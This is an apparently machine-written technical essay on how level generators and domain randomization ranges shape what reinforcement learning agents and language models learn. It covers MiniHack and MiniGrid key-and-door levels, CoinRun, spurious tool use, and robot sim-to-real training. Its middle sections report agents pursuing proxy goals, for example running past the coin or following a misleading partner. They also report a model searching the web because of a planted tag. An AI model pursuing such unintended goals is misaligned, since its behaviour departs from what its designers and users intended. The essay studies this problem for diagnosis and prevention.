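Soemers and colleagues observe that testbeds with description languages are less popular as benchmarks than collections of ready-made environments, but NetHack environments remain in use. Facebook's original repository for the NetHack Learning Environment, the software that MiniHack runs on, became read-only in May 2024, but a community group continues the project. MiniHack's own repository now uses the current Gymnasium interface. EnvCommons' *NetHack* packages the full game as a test for agents that send individual keystrokes, and Mosaic's *MiniHack* page lists the smaller tasks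 as part of a larger platform.

The future of des-files is uncertain because NetHack 5.0.0, which the NetHack DevTeam (2026) released on May 2, replaces them with Lua, a general-purpose programming language. MiniHack's files are written for the older 3.6 series. The switch to Lua is the opposite of what Soemers and colleagues recommend, and it will make levels written for the new version harder to analyze without running them.

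### A key and a door, written twice

Both MiniGrid and MiniHack include tasks in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. Here is a small version as a des-file:

```
MAZE: "keydoor", ' '
GEOMETRY: center,center
MAP
-------
|..|..|
|..|..|
|..|..|
-------
ENDMAP
REGION: (0,0,6,4), lit, "ordinary"
$left = selection: fillrect (1,1,2,3)
$door = { (3,1),(3,2),(3,3) }
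SHUFFLE: $door
DOOR: locked, $door[0]
OBJECT: ('(',"skeleton key"), rndcoord($left)
STAIR: (5,3), down
BRANCH: (1,1,2,3),(0,0,0,0)
```

And here is a version in MiniGrid's style, for a grid of the same size. The upper limit of `_rand_int` is exclusive, so the wall is in column 2, 3 or 4:

```
def _gen_grid(self, width, height):
    self.grid = Grid(width, height)
    self.grid.wall_rect(0, 0, width, height)
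    wall = self._rand_int(2, 5)
    self.grid.vert_wall(wall, 0)
    door = Door("yellow", is_locked=True)
    self.put_obj(door, wall, self._rand_int(1, 4))
    left = dict(top=(1, 1), size=(wall - 1, 3))
    self.place_agent(**left)
    self.place_obj(Key("yellow"), **left)
    self.put_obj(Goal(), 5, 3)
    self.mission = "open the door and reach the goal"
```

The des-file has six places for the key, six for the agent and three for the door, which makes 108 equally likely levels. NetHack lets a character and an object share a square, so the agent starts on top of the key in one sixth of these levels. MiniGrid doesn't allow this, so its agent always starts on a different square from the key.

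The Python version has 1,296 possible levels, counting the four directions the agent can face, and they are not equally likely. The wall is equally likely to be in each of three columns, but column 2 leaves only three squares on the left, while column 4 leaves nine. Each level with the wall in column 2 is therefore 12 times as likely as each level with it in column 4. The key is in the leftmost column 61% of the time, compared with 50% in the des-file, although neither text specifies a preferred column. If the room were dark, an agent trained on the Python version would benefit from searching along the left wall first.

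Other differences come from the engines. A MiniGrid door opens whenever the agent uses the right key, while Samvelyan and colleagues note that opening doors in MiniHack involves chance. MiniGrid's keys and doors also have colors, so an author could add a second key of the wrong color to find out whether an agent had learned "take the matching key" or "take any key". The des-file format cannot describe that level because NetHack's keys and doors have no colors.

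Whether the agent needs the key depends on which actions it can take, and this is set outside both texts. In NetHack, a character can kick a locked door open, and one group of MiniHack tasks is designed to teach this. MiniHack's *KeyRoom* task allows only moving, picking up objects and applying them, so the agent cannot kick the door. With the full set of actions, an agent could reach the staircase in the same levels, for the same reward, without learning to use the key.

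Neither version discourages an agent from wanting keys for their own sake, because every level requires the key. An author could fix this in the des-file by leaving the door open in a fifth of the levels:

```
IF [20%] { DOOR: open, $door[0] } ELSE { DOOR: locked, $door[0] }
```

How much this helps depends on the reward. MiniGrid's reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit), so with a limit of 100 steps, an unnecessary 8-step detour to get the key lowers the reward by 0.072. MiniHack's default reward has no such penalty, so the detour matters only through the discount factor.

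Room size can also affect whether agents learn a task, even though changing it barely alters the description. In MiniHack's own key-and-door task, all of Samvelyan and colleagues' 2021 baseline agents solved the version with a 5-by-5 room, and none solved the 15-by-15 version. The reward was the same in both, but an agent that acts at random in the larger room almost never completes the whole sequence, so it has nothing to learn from. The training and test levels came from the same distribution, so the agents failed to learn rather than to generalize.

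### What an author can check, and what escapes

A reader can spot some mistakes in a des-file before anyone trains an agent. An example in MiniHack's tutorial lists four monsters and picks one with the roll `1d4`. The list starts at index 0, so the first monster, a lich, can never appear, and rolling a 4 gives an index past the end of the list. Another page of the documentation correctly uses `1d4 - 1`. The same mistake could be harder to notice in a long generator written in ordinary code.

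Solvability is harder to judge from the text, but a program can easily test it on sampled levels by searching for a path from the start to the key, then to the door and the goal. The format also has a flag that repairs disconnected levels. According to NetHackWiki, the engine first tries to add a secret door, then a hole or trapdoor, and finally an item that helps the player escape. Such repairs change the distribution because escape items become more common in the levels where the agent would otherwise be stuck.

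An author can also look for kinds of levels that never occur. `MAZEWALK` normally produces mazes without loops. In such a maze, an agent that follows one wall eventually passes through every corridor, so it always finds the exit without learning where exits are. Mazes with loops would distinguish this agent from one that has learned where exits are, and an author can create them by drawing a few extra floor squares into the map.

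The structure of the file determines how objects are correlated. Two objects placed from the same shuffled list get different positions, as with the dragon and the staircase. When the file makes a random choice once, before a loop, every copy the loop creates shares the result. In one of Samvelyan and colleagues' examples, the file shuffles lava, water and ice once and then draws two rivers with the first item on the list, so both rivers are always made of the same material. An agent trained on these levels can infer the second river's material from the first. If the shuffle were inside the loop, the rivers would match only a third of the time.

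These checks don't cover the engine's rules. Even the guarantee that paths connect the corners of the hide-and-seek room depends on how the agent can move. Squares in a random line of floor may touch only diagonally, which is enough for an agent that can step diagonally, as in MiniHack's navigation tasks, but not for one limited to four directions. The checks also don't cover the dragon's strength, the chance that a key turns in its lock or the time limit. To learn how these affect the distribution, an author has to run the game many times with the same character, actions and software version that training will use, and record what happens.

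## How level generators create misleading cues for the goal

In the hide-and-seek level, the dragon and the staircase never share a corner, because the author placed both from a single shuffled list. An agent can learn a regularity like this instead of its goal. The best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game from OpenAI. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to measure how well agents handle new levels. Its generator varies the platforms, obstacles and monsters, but the character always starts at the far left and the only coin is always at the far right. The reward is correct, because an agent can earn it only by collecting the coin. But an agent that has learned to run to the right-hand end earns as much as one that has learned to collect coins.

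Both goals fit the levels equally well, so which one the agent learns depends on the algorithm's inductive bias. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy goal when it depends on simpler features than the true goal, or when the agent achieves it more often. Running right depends on simpler features because the agent doesn't have to tell a coin from the background.

### Wrong goal, lost skill or faulty reward

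A low score in a new level, such as a CoinRun level with the coin moved to the middle, doesn't show why an agent failed.

- If the agent runs into a monster or gets stuck, it has lost some of its capability.
- If it dodges every monster, runs past the coin and carries on to the end, its goal has misgeneralized.
- If the designer had mistakenly written a reward for reaching the end, the same run would earn full marks, and the fault would lie in the reward.

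An agent's score on the written reward shows whether it is exploiting a faulty reward or has a misgeneralized goal, because it scores well only in the first case.

Deciding whether an agent has learned the wrong goal or lost its skill takes more judgment. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues calculate the probability that an agent is heading for a particular square rather than reacting in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. On constructed paths in a small gridworld, this probability was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's former location, but only 0.07 for a path that wandered after the starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

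In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the agent must still be capable of pursuing the intended goal. They judge this by whether a little extra training would lead the agent to pursue that goal.

### Fixed positions

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents generally ran past it. They did so far less often when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and less often still when the share was larger.

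An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the number it collects overstates how much it is pursuing them. To correct for this, Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. If an agent collected 40% of visible coins and 30% of invisible ones, only the 10-point difference would be evidence that it responded to coins. Their agents missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, even after training with the coin always at the end of the level, so the coin had some influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and got nearly identical scores for visible and invisible coins.

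The end of a CoinRun level also has a wall, which gave the agents a second cue. Each agent has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies from the same levels.

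In a maze experiment, Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, a mouse, with the cheese always in the upper right corner. It later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, the mouse kept using the location as a cue until the region was quite large. Yet in Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, agents learned to collect coins anywhere after training with coins spread over just the last 20% of the level. One possible reason is that a CoinRun agent passes close to most coins on its way right, while a mouse heading for the corner may need a completely different route to reach the cheese.

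### Features that always appear together

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. The line's position varied, but its color and shape did not. They then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where the red line blocked the way.

An agent trained to reach a yellow line may learn to detect it in a single color channel rather than learning the color yellow. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so the agent can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green grid alone. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simple maze. When they replaced the red line in the test with a green one, many agents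 chose the green line over the yellow gem. With plain black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, and many had no strong preference.

These agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. One agent in a batch of 512 had a strong preference that none of the others shared. A designer who tests one agent carefully may therefore learn little about another agent trained on levels from the same generator.

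Shape can influence an agent's choices more than color does, as Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then tested them with more than 250 pairs of objects. They also trained agents on two objects in succession and found that features of the first object still attracted the agents after the second stage. If both objects were red, the second stage strengthened the agent's attraction to red, and the agent learned less about the new shape. When an agent is trained in several stages, the latest generator therefore only partly explains its goal.

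### Counts, episode length and the agent's own skill

In another game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

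A language model can pick up a misleading cue, such as a fixed number of unknowns, without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns. Each example included questions to the user for both values before the answer. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher responded with "What's 6?"

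Short training episodes can leave out situations that arise later. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent gets a reward of +1 for eating an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. Shields give no reward, but a shielded agent destroys any monster it meets. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples afterward. There are almost always monsters in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes had little practice acting without monsters around. In 200-step tests, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

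The 25-step agents ate some apples in training and never got a reward for collecting a shield. This gave them some evidence about the true goal, but overvaluing shields reduced their reward too little for training to correct it. In the tests they fell between the two extremes, collecting too many shields but not ignoring apples.

An agent's own lack of skill can have the same effect. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent to chop trees in a world that never resets and where trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent chopped so badly that there were always plenty of trees, and chopping as fast as possible was also the best long-term policy. As it improved, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop less.

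### Scripted partners

Other characters in a level can also be a cue, especially if they always behave correctly. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a 3D world that has to visit colored spheres in an order it isn't given. It gains reward for each correct sphere, loses reward for each wrong one, and observes the rewards it has received. In training, a partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

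In the test, the partner visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent kept following it despite seeing repeated penalties, and scored far below a policy that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck, a loss of capability that did less damage.

The training partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent had to remember the order. This discouraged the agent from relying on the partner always being there. But the generator never produced a bad partner, so training gave the agent no reason to distrust one.

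### Why varied scenery did not help

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues usually trained on 100,000 different levels. If all of them have the coin at the right-hand end, none is a distinguishing level for "run right", and adding a million more from the same generator leaves the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels at zero. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels gives about 2,000 in which an agent that ignores the coin will often miss it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later showed that how small this share can be depends on how training chooses its levels.

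Varied scenery may be necessary for goal misgeneralization. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 CoinRun levels. An agent that has only memorized its levels tends to fail in a new one because it lacks the skills to play it. With more variety, agents learn to jump, dodge and navigate in unfamiliar levels, and they can then use these skills to run past the coin.

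Testing on new seeds doesn't reveal the problem either. Cobbe and colleagues used the same generator for training and test levels, so the coin was at the right-hand end in both. An agent with a high test score could get through unfamiliar levels, but it wasn't necessarily looking for the coin. Their harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, removes this cue by scattering several coins at random, but they introduced it as a second test of overfitting, not as a remedy for a wrong goal.

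### How to audit a generator

An author can look for misleading cues before training by listing every feature that predicts reward. The key-and-door task, written earlier as a des-file and in Python, is small enough that the author can make this list by hand. In both versions, the goal is always in the bottom right square of the right-hand room. An agent that always goes to that square, using the key on the way, earns full reward in every level.

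If the author placed the goal at random in the right-hand room, it would still always be behind the door. The goal should therefore be on the agent's side of the door in some levels.

The list should include features that never change. Software that computes correlations will miss them, because a correlation is undefined when either quantity is constant. The list should also describe the levels as the agent receives them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the original maze study shrank its images so much that about half the lines but only about a fifth of the gems disappeared.

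The second step is to measure how closely each remaining feature tracks the reward or the object that matters. In the video game Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that an agent can therefore place its own paddle by watching the opponent's instead of the ball. Recording both positions over many frames of play and calculating their correlation could reveal a cue like this. Random play is a convenient way to sample, but it can miss situations that only a skilled agent reaches, such as the forest with hardly any trees left, so the measurement is worth repeating with a trained agent.

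The last step is to break each regularity separately in levels kept out of training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, did this for a language model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, which benefit from searching, and 500 math problems, which benefit from code. In one version, every factual question began with a meaningless tag that looked like a web index entry. They then gave the model each test problem twice, with and without the tag, and calculated

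$$\Delta = P(\text{search} \mid \text{problem with tag}) - P(\text{search} \mid \text{same problem without tag})$$

On grade-school math problems, the model searched the web 40.1% of the time with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so someone checking only the answers would probably have missed the extra searches. The difference in search rates disappeared when Yang and colleagues penalized each tool call that another model judged unnecessary.

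Putting tags that suggested code before the math problems in training had little effect on how often the model used Python for factual questions. Yang and colleagues point out that the model had improved a lot at the factual questions during training but hardly at all at math. In their experiments, a tag became a cue only for a tool that the model had learned to use well. If this holds more widely, an agent that passes an audit early in training could fail the same audit once it is more skilled.

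A few precautions make the results easier to interpret:

- Measure skill separately from preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded how long agents took to reach any object, about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one.
- Include an invisible-object baseline. In their mazes, agents stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on the way to the real one.
- Train several agents with different seeds.
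- After adding the broken levels to training, make new ones for testing.

An audit can't cover every feature that stays constant in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. It might keep booking restaurants after she starts to prefer video calls. Few authors would have thought to list the absence of a pandemic as a constant feature of its training.

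### Did the designers plant the cues?

A weakness of most of these experiments is that the researchers planted the misleading cues that the agents learned. They put the cheese in the corner, doubled the number of chests and added the tags. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were designed to fail and therefore provide little evidence of how common the problem is.

CoinRun is a partial exception because OpenAI's original generator already put every coin at the far right, even though the game was meant to measure generalization. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues only had to move the coin to expose the cue. Shah and colleagues also count the partner-following agent as a case found "in the wild", since another team had trained it for a different study. But that team also trained the agent to predict its partner's position, which may have encouraged following as much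 as the levels did.

#### Cues in ordinary Atari games

In Pong, the opponent's paddle is an unintended cue that went unnoticed for years. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined an agent that beat the computer more than 95% of the time and found that it paid little attention to the approaching ball. The paper concluded that the agent had overfitted to its predictable opponent. When Delfosse and colleagues later hid the opponent's paddle, their agent could no longer catch the ball. Maps of which parts of the image mattered had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked reassuring. These maps can show that an object matters to an agent's decision, but not how the agent uses it.

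It is less clear that the Pong agent had the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish a shortcut in what an agent pursues from a shortcut in how it acts. An agent that is trying to return the ball but locates it by watching the other paddle has taken a shortcut in how it acts, and hiding the paddle takes away its means of locating the ball. Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem without changing the game by removing the opponent's position from the information the agent received.

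Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar cues across Atari games. They mostly made the games easier, for instance by stopping all the traffic on a road a chicken has to cross, so that added difficulty was unlikely to explain a lower score. Across 15 games, people who had practiced for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13 of the altered versions, while even the most robust standard agent lost more than half its score on 10.

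The failure rate in those 15 games doesn't apply to Atari as a whole, because Blüml and colleagues chose games in which most agents got worse. The failures also differ in kind. In Kangaroo, agents fight monkeys instead of rescuing the kangaroo's child, but the game awards points for fighting, so this looks more like a faulty reward than a misgeneralized goal.

#### Math problems that always have an answer

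The clearest example in language models of a misleading cue that researchers didn't plant comes from ordinary math training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, all of which had answers. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Training made the models much less likely to give that reply to unanswerable problems, and one model's refusal rate on them fell from 30% to 8%.

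Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made for example by deleting a necessary fact. Their reward rule gave 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem and 1 for declining an unanswerable one. These are the refusal rates on a separate set of unanswerable math problems:

| Model | Trained on answerable problems only | 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
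| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% |

Replacing 1% of the problems had little effect, and the small math model needed 30% replaced. Replacing 10% usually lowered accuracy on answerable problems by no more than 5 points, but by up to 10 points on one competition set.

This fits the definition of goal misgeneralization fairly well, although Shi and colleagues don't use the term and blame rewards that fail to discourage overconfident answers. When every problem has an answer, "always give an answer" earns the same reward as "answer if the problem can be answered", and a rule that rewards refusals on unanswerable problems never applies. Once unanswerable problems were included, the two instruction-tuned models in the table learned to refuse within about 50 training steps, which suggests that they already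 had most of the necessary skill.

Training on unanswerable math problems also raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions from 1% to 94%. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But every factual question in their tests was unanswerable, so a model that had learned to refuse everything except solvable math problems would have scored just as well.

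## How domain randomization ranges specify what a policy should ignore

An author who finds a misleading cue in a level generator can break it by varying that feature during training. Roboticists do this with many features at once, because their simulators differ from real robots in ways they can't fully measure. Their usual method is domain randomization, which draws each physical or visual quantity afresh from a table of ranges. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, trained a 100 kg humanoid robot to walk in simulation with a table that included these rows:

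| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Ground friction | 0.6 to 1.4 times the default |
| Mass of each body part | 0.6 to 1.4 times the default |
| Motor strength | 0.8 to 1.2 times the default |
| Delay between decision and movement | 0 to 10 ms |
| Random push | 0 to 0.5 m/s |

Robots that use cameras get similar ranges for lighting, surface textures and camera position.

As with the mazes, training maximizes the average return over levels. Each level is now one full set of parameter values, which *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) writes as $\xi$. The reward rule is the same for every $\xi$, so the table lists differences that should not change the outcome. The humanoid should follow its speed command whether the delay is 0 or 10 ms, though it may have to move differently to do so. It usually can't observe $\xi$ directly.

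### Ignoring, compromising and adapting

What a policy learns from a randomized feature depends on whether the feature affects the best action and whether the robot can detect it.

- If the feature doesn't affect what the robot should do, the policy can learn to ignore it. A robot that always trains at a white table may use the white surface to locate a cup. Once the table's color changes every episode, that no longer works.
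- If the feature matters but the robot can't detect it, the policy has to compromise. A robot that doesn't know how slippery the floor is may walk slowly everywhere.
- If the feature matters and the robot can detect it, the policy can adapt, for instance by slowing down only on slippery floors.

A row such as "friction: 0.2 to 1.0" looks the same in each case. The result depends on the robot's sensors and on whether its policy has memory, and the table includes neither.

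Ranges can also determine which goal an agent learns. The maze agent discussed earlier learned to reach a yellow line and later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. If training had randomized the line's color, color would not have helped the agent find it, and the ranges would have specified the goal as a line. Randomizing the shape instead would have specified the goal as something yellow, even with the same reward for reaching the object.

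### A robot that can't sense friction

Suppose a robot can't sense friction and must pick one walking speed $s$ for all floors. It earns $s$ if the floor's friction is at least $s$. Otherwise it falls and earns nothing. If friction is uniform between $a$ and $b$, a speed in that range has an average return of

$$V(s) = s\cdot\frac{b-s}{b-a}$$

This is highest at $s = b/2$. If $b/2$ is lower than $a$, the robot does best at $a$, the fastest speed that is safe on every floor.

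| Friction range | Best speed | Worlds in which it falls | Average return | Average return if it could sense friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.5 | 37.5% | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 0 to 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 33.3% | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The reward is the same in every row. The robot moves more slowly under the second range than under the first, but it also starts to fall, because a speed safe on the most slippery floors would lose too much reward on all the others.

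Adding slipperier floors, with friction as low as 0, doesn't slow the robot but makes it fall more often. Removing the floors with the most grip slows it to 0.4. A designer could get the same speed by keeping the range at 0.2 to 1.0 and adding a penalty of 0.2 for each fall, so changing the range and changing the reward can specify the same behavior here.

Widening a range is therefore an unreliable way to make a robot careful, but a designer can change the objective instead. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe EPOpt, a method that trains on the worst part of the distribution rather than on its average. If the robot above trained on its worst tenth of worlds, with friction from 0.2 to 1.0, it would walk at a speed of 0.2, set by the lower limit of the range, and never fall.

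In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained two policies for a real robot, one to race down a mountain-bike trail and another to do parkour. They changed the terrain and episode length between the two but kept the reward weights fixed. On the parkour course, the easiest way to cross a gap was to roll through it, so they put a beam in the gap to make the robot jump, without changing the reward.

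They also randomized features of the terrain that the policy should ignore. They added random bumps, slopes and waves to the generated trails, and sometimes trees or stones beside the path, so that the policy couldn't rely on the regular outlines their generator produced. For parkour, they flipped the label of points on the path's edge between "path" and "not path" with 8% probability. To succeed in this training, a policy has to tolerate small errors in its map of where the path ends.

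### Policies with memory

The last column of the friction table shows the reward the robot could get by matching its speed to each floor. Few robots measure friction directly, but a policy with memory can infer it from how the feet have slipped. He and Xu describe two ways to train such a policy. In one, a teacher policy receives the simulator's true values, and a student learns to copy its actions from sensor history alone. In the other, called rapid motor adaptation, a separate module estimates the hidden properties of the environment from recent history. This method let a four-legged robot adjust within a fraction of a second.

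A policy with memory can adapt only if its history contains informative measurements and training has taught it to use them, as Lee (2026) points out in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*.

The range of friction used in training affects whether a robot learns to test the floor. Suppose the robot can spend the first tenth of an episode testing the floor, earning nothing, and then walk as fast as the friction allows. With friction from 0.2 to 1.0, testing earns an average of 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6), compared with at most 0.31 without testing. With friction from 0.75 to 0.85, testing earns an average of 0.72, but always walking at 0.75 earns 0.75. Training on the narrow range would therefore teach the robot not to test the floor, and nobody could tell from its training score that it might ever need to.

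### From plain images to a Rubik's Cube

Visual domain randomization dates from 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. According to He and Xu, the detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. In 2018, Peng and colleagues extended randomization to mass, friction, damping and delay, and their robot arm pushed real objects without further training.

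OpenAI combined visual and physical randomization in 2018 to train a robot hand to turn an object in its fingers. In 2019 it used automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves, to train the hand to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube.

### How wide is too wide?

Wide ranges can make a policy less precise. Lee explains that a policy trained across very different dynamics may favor actions that are safe in all of them, and so move conservatively even on a robot that behaves exactly as its designers measured. This loss of precision also grows with the number of parameters. If ten parameters vary independently and uniformly, the chance that all ten land in the middle half of their ranges is 1 in 1,024, so few training episodes have dynamics close to the measured ones.

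Cha and colleagues compared three tables for their humanoid. The last column is the error in following a forward speed command.

| Table | Friction and mass | Motor strength | Largest delay | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | ±10% | 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | 0.6 to 1.4 | ±20% | 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | ±30% | 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

The error was lowest with the table of middle width. Sideways and turning errors hardly differed between the tables. The 0.201 m/s matches a result that Cha and colleagues report from a second simulator, so these figures apparently don't come from the real robot. That may also explain why the narrow table did worst. The second simulator computes physics somewhat differently, so a policy had to tolerate some variation even in a test with standard settings. The best width for this robot and this command is weak evidence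 of the best width for another machine.

### What a table can't vary

A table can only vary what the simulator exposes. Cha and colleagues make this precise by rewriting the equations of motion. Let $s$ be the robot's full state, $\ddot q$ the accelerations of its joints and $p$ the parameters drawn from the table. In condensed form, their result is

$$D(s,\ddot q) = u + e(s;p)$$

The left side, $D$, describes the robot with its default parameters, including inertia, velocity effects, gravity and ground contact. The right side contains the motor torque $u$ and an extra torque $e$, which has exactly the same effect on the robot as all the randomized parameters combined. The simulator's formulas determine which functions of the state $e can be, and the table only selects among them. For example, if the simulator treats joints as rigid, changing the mass or friction cannot make them springy.

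To test this, Cha and colleagues added springs to the joints after training. Without the springs, the three policies trained with the reference table averaged 0.42 m/s when commanded to move at 0.8 m/s. With the springs, two collapsed and the third made no progress. Their own method replaces most of the table with a small neural network that pushes on the joints depending on the robot's state, with new random weights every episode. Policies trained this way averaged 0.83 m/s without the springs and 0.36 m/s with them. When the real robot walked on a soft gym mat, every policy trained with the table fell, while every policy trained with random networks stayed up.

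The table-trained policies reached only about half the commanded speed before anyone added a spring, so part of the difference may come from a weak baseline. The random networks are also hard to review as a specification, because nobody can tell from a distribution over network weights which physical differences the robot should tolerate, whereas an engineer can read "delay: 0 to 10 ms" and object to it.

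### Which features to vary

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, compared five kinds of randomization in more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. Its policy was a vision-language-action model, a network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. For each of five tasks, such as placing a cup on a coaster, the model learned by imitating 100 simulated demonstrations. Averaged over the tasks, it succeeded in the real world at these rates:

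| Feature randomized in training | Real-world success |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background textures | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

Varying the table height helped most, although the height changed by only 3 cm in either direction. The policy should not ignore table height, because the hand has to stop at a different point for each height. A policy trained at a single height can memorize how far to reach, whereas one trained at varying heights has to use visual input to judge the distance. The ranking depends on the chosen limits, since 3 cm of height and a library of textures have no common scale.

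Randomization also helped when the policies learned from reward. A slightly different version of the model had a success rate of 5.6% when trained only by imitation in an unvaried simulation. Reinforcement learning in the same simulation raised this to 33.4%, and adding randomization raised it to 42.8%.

Jin and colleagues also changed how often the simulator drew new values. Drawing a new background at every time step, rather than once per episode, raised success at placing the cup from 10% to 23%. A background that changes at every step can't serve as a landmark, even within an episode. The same schedule could be harmful for friction. If friction changes at random on every step, past steps don't help predict it, so a policy with memory gains nothing by learning to estimate it. The schedule is therefore part of the specification, though tables of ranges often omit it.

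### Parameters that belong together

Most tables of randomization ranges list each parameter on its own row, which makes it easy for software to draw the parameters independently. Real quantities are often linked. For example, a robot might be trained to lift cubic boxes with sides of 10 to 30 cm and masses of 0.5 to 10 kg. Both ranges are reasonable, but independent draws can produce a 10 cm box that weighs 10 kg, nearly as dense as lead, or a 30 cm box that weighs 500 g, about as light as packing foam. If real boxes have densities between 0.1 and 1 kg per liter, about 40% of the training worlds contain a box that the robot will never encounter in practice.

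Preparing for impossible boxes wastes effort and may make the robot more cautious than it needs to be. In a real warehouse, bigger boxes also tend to be heavier, so a robot could use size to decide how firmly to grip before it lifts. But size doesn't predict weight in the randomized worlds, so training gives the policy no reason to use it. Lee warns that inconsistent combinations of parameters can "teach the wrong invariances", and recommends ranges that preserve the dependencies between them.

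An author can fix the box example by drawing size and density and computing the mass from them, or by discarding impossible pairs of size and mass, as a Scenic `require` statement would. The two fixes allow similar boxes but give them different probabilities, for the same reason as in the speed-and-gap programs.

### Ways to set the limits

According to He and Xu, engineers still choose most ranges by trial and error. Lee advises measuring the robot's important properties first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. An early result with a four-legged robot supports this order. Randomizing its dynamics wasn't enough to make it walk in the real world until its designers improved their model of the motors. Hand-written limits have the advantage that someone can defend each one, unless the designer adjusted them until the test results looked good.

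#### Fitting ranges to data

The method that Fickinger and colleagues analyze starts from recordings of the real system. Each recorded transition consists of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. The method picks the distribution $p_\phi$ over simulator parameters that makes the recordings $\mathcal{D}$ most likely:

$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_\phi \sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal{D}} \log\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s'\mid s,a)\big]$$

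As the data grows, the fitted distribution provably shrinks to a single point, the true parameter values, if some setting of the simulator matches the real system exactly and the recordings include situations in which different parameters lead to different results. If the robot barely moves, for example, many values of friction fit the data equally well, and the estimate approaches the set of all distributions that explain the data equally well. These results don't establish how well a policy trained on the fitted distribution will perform.

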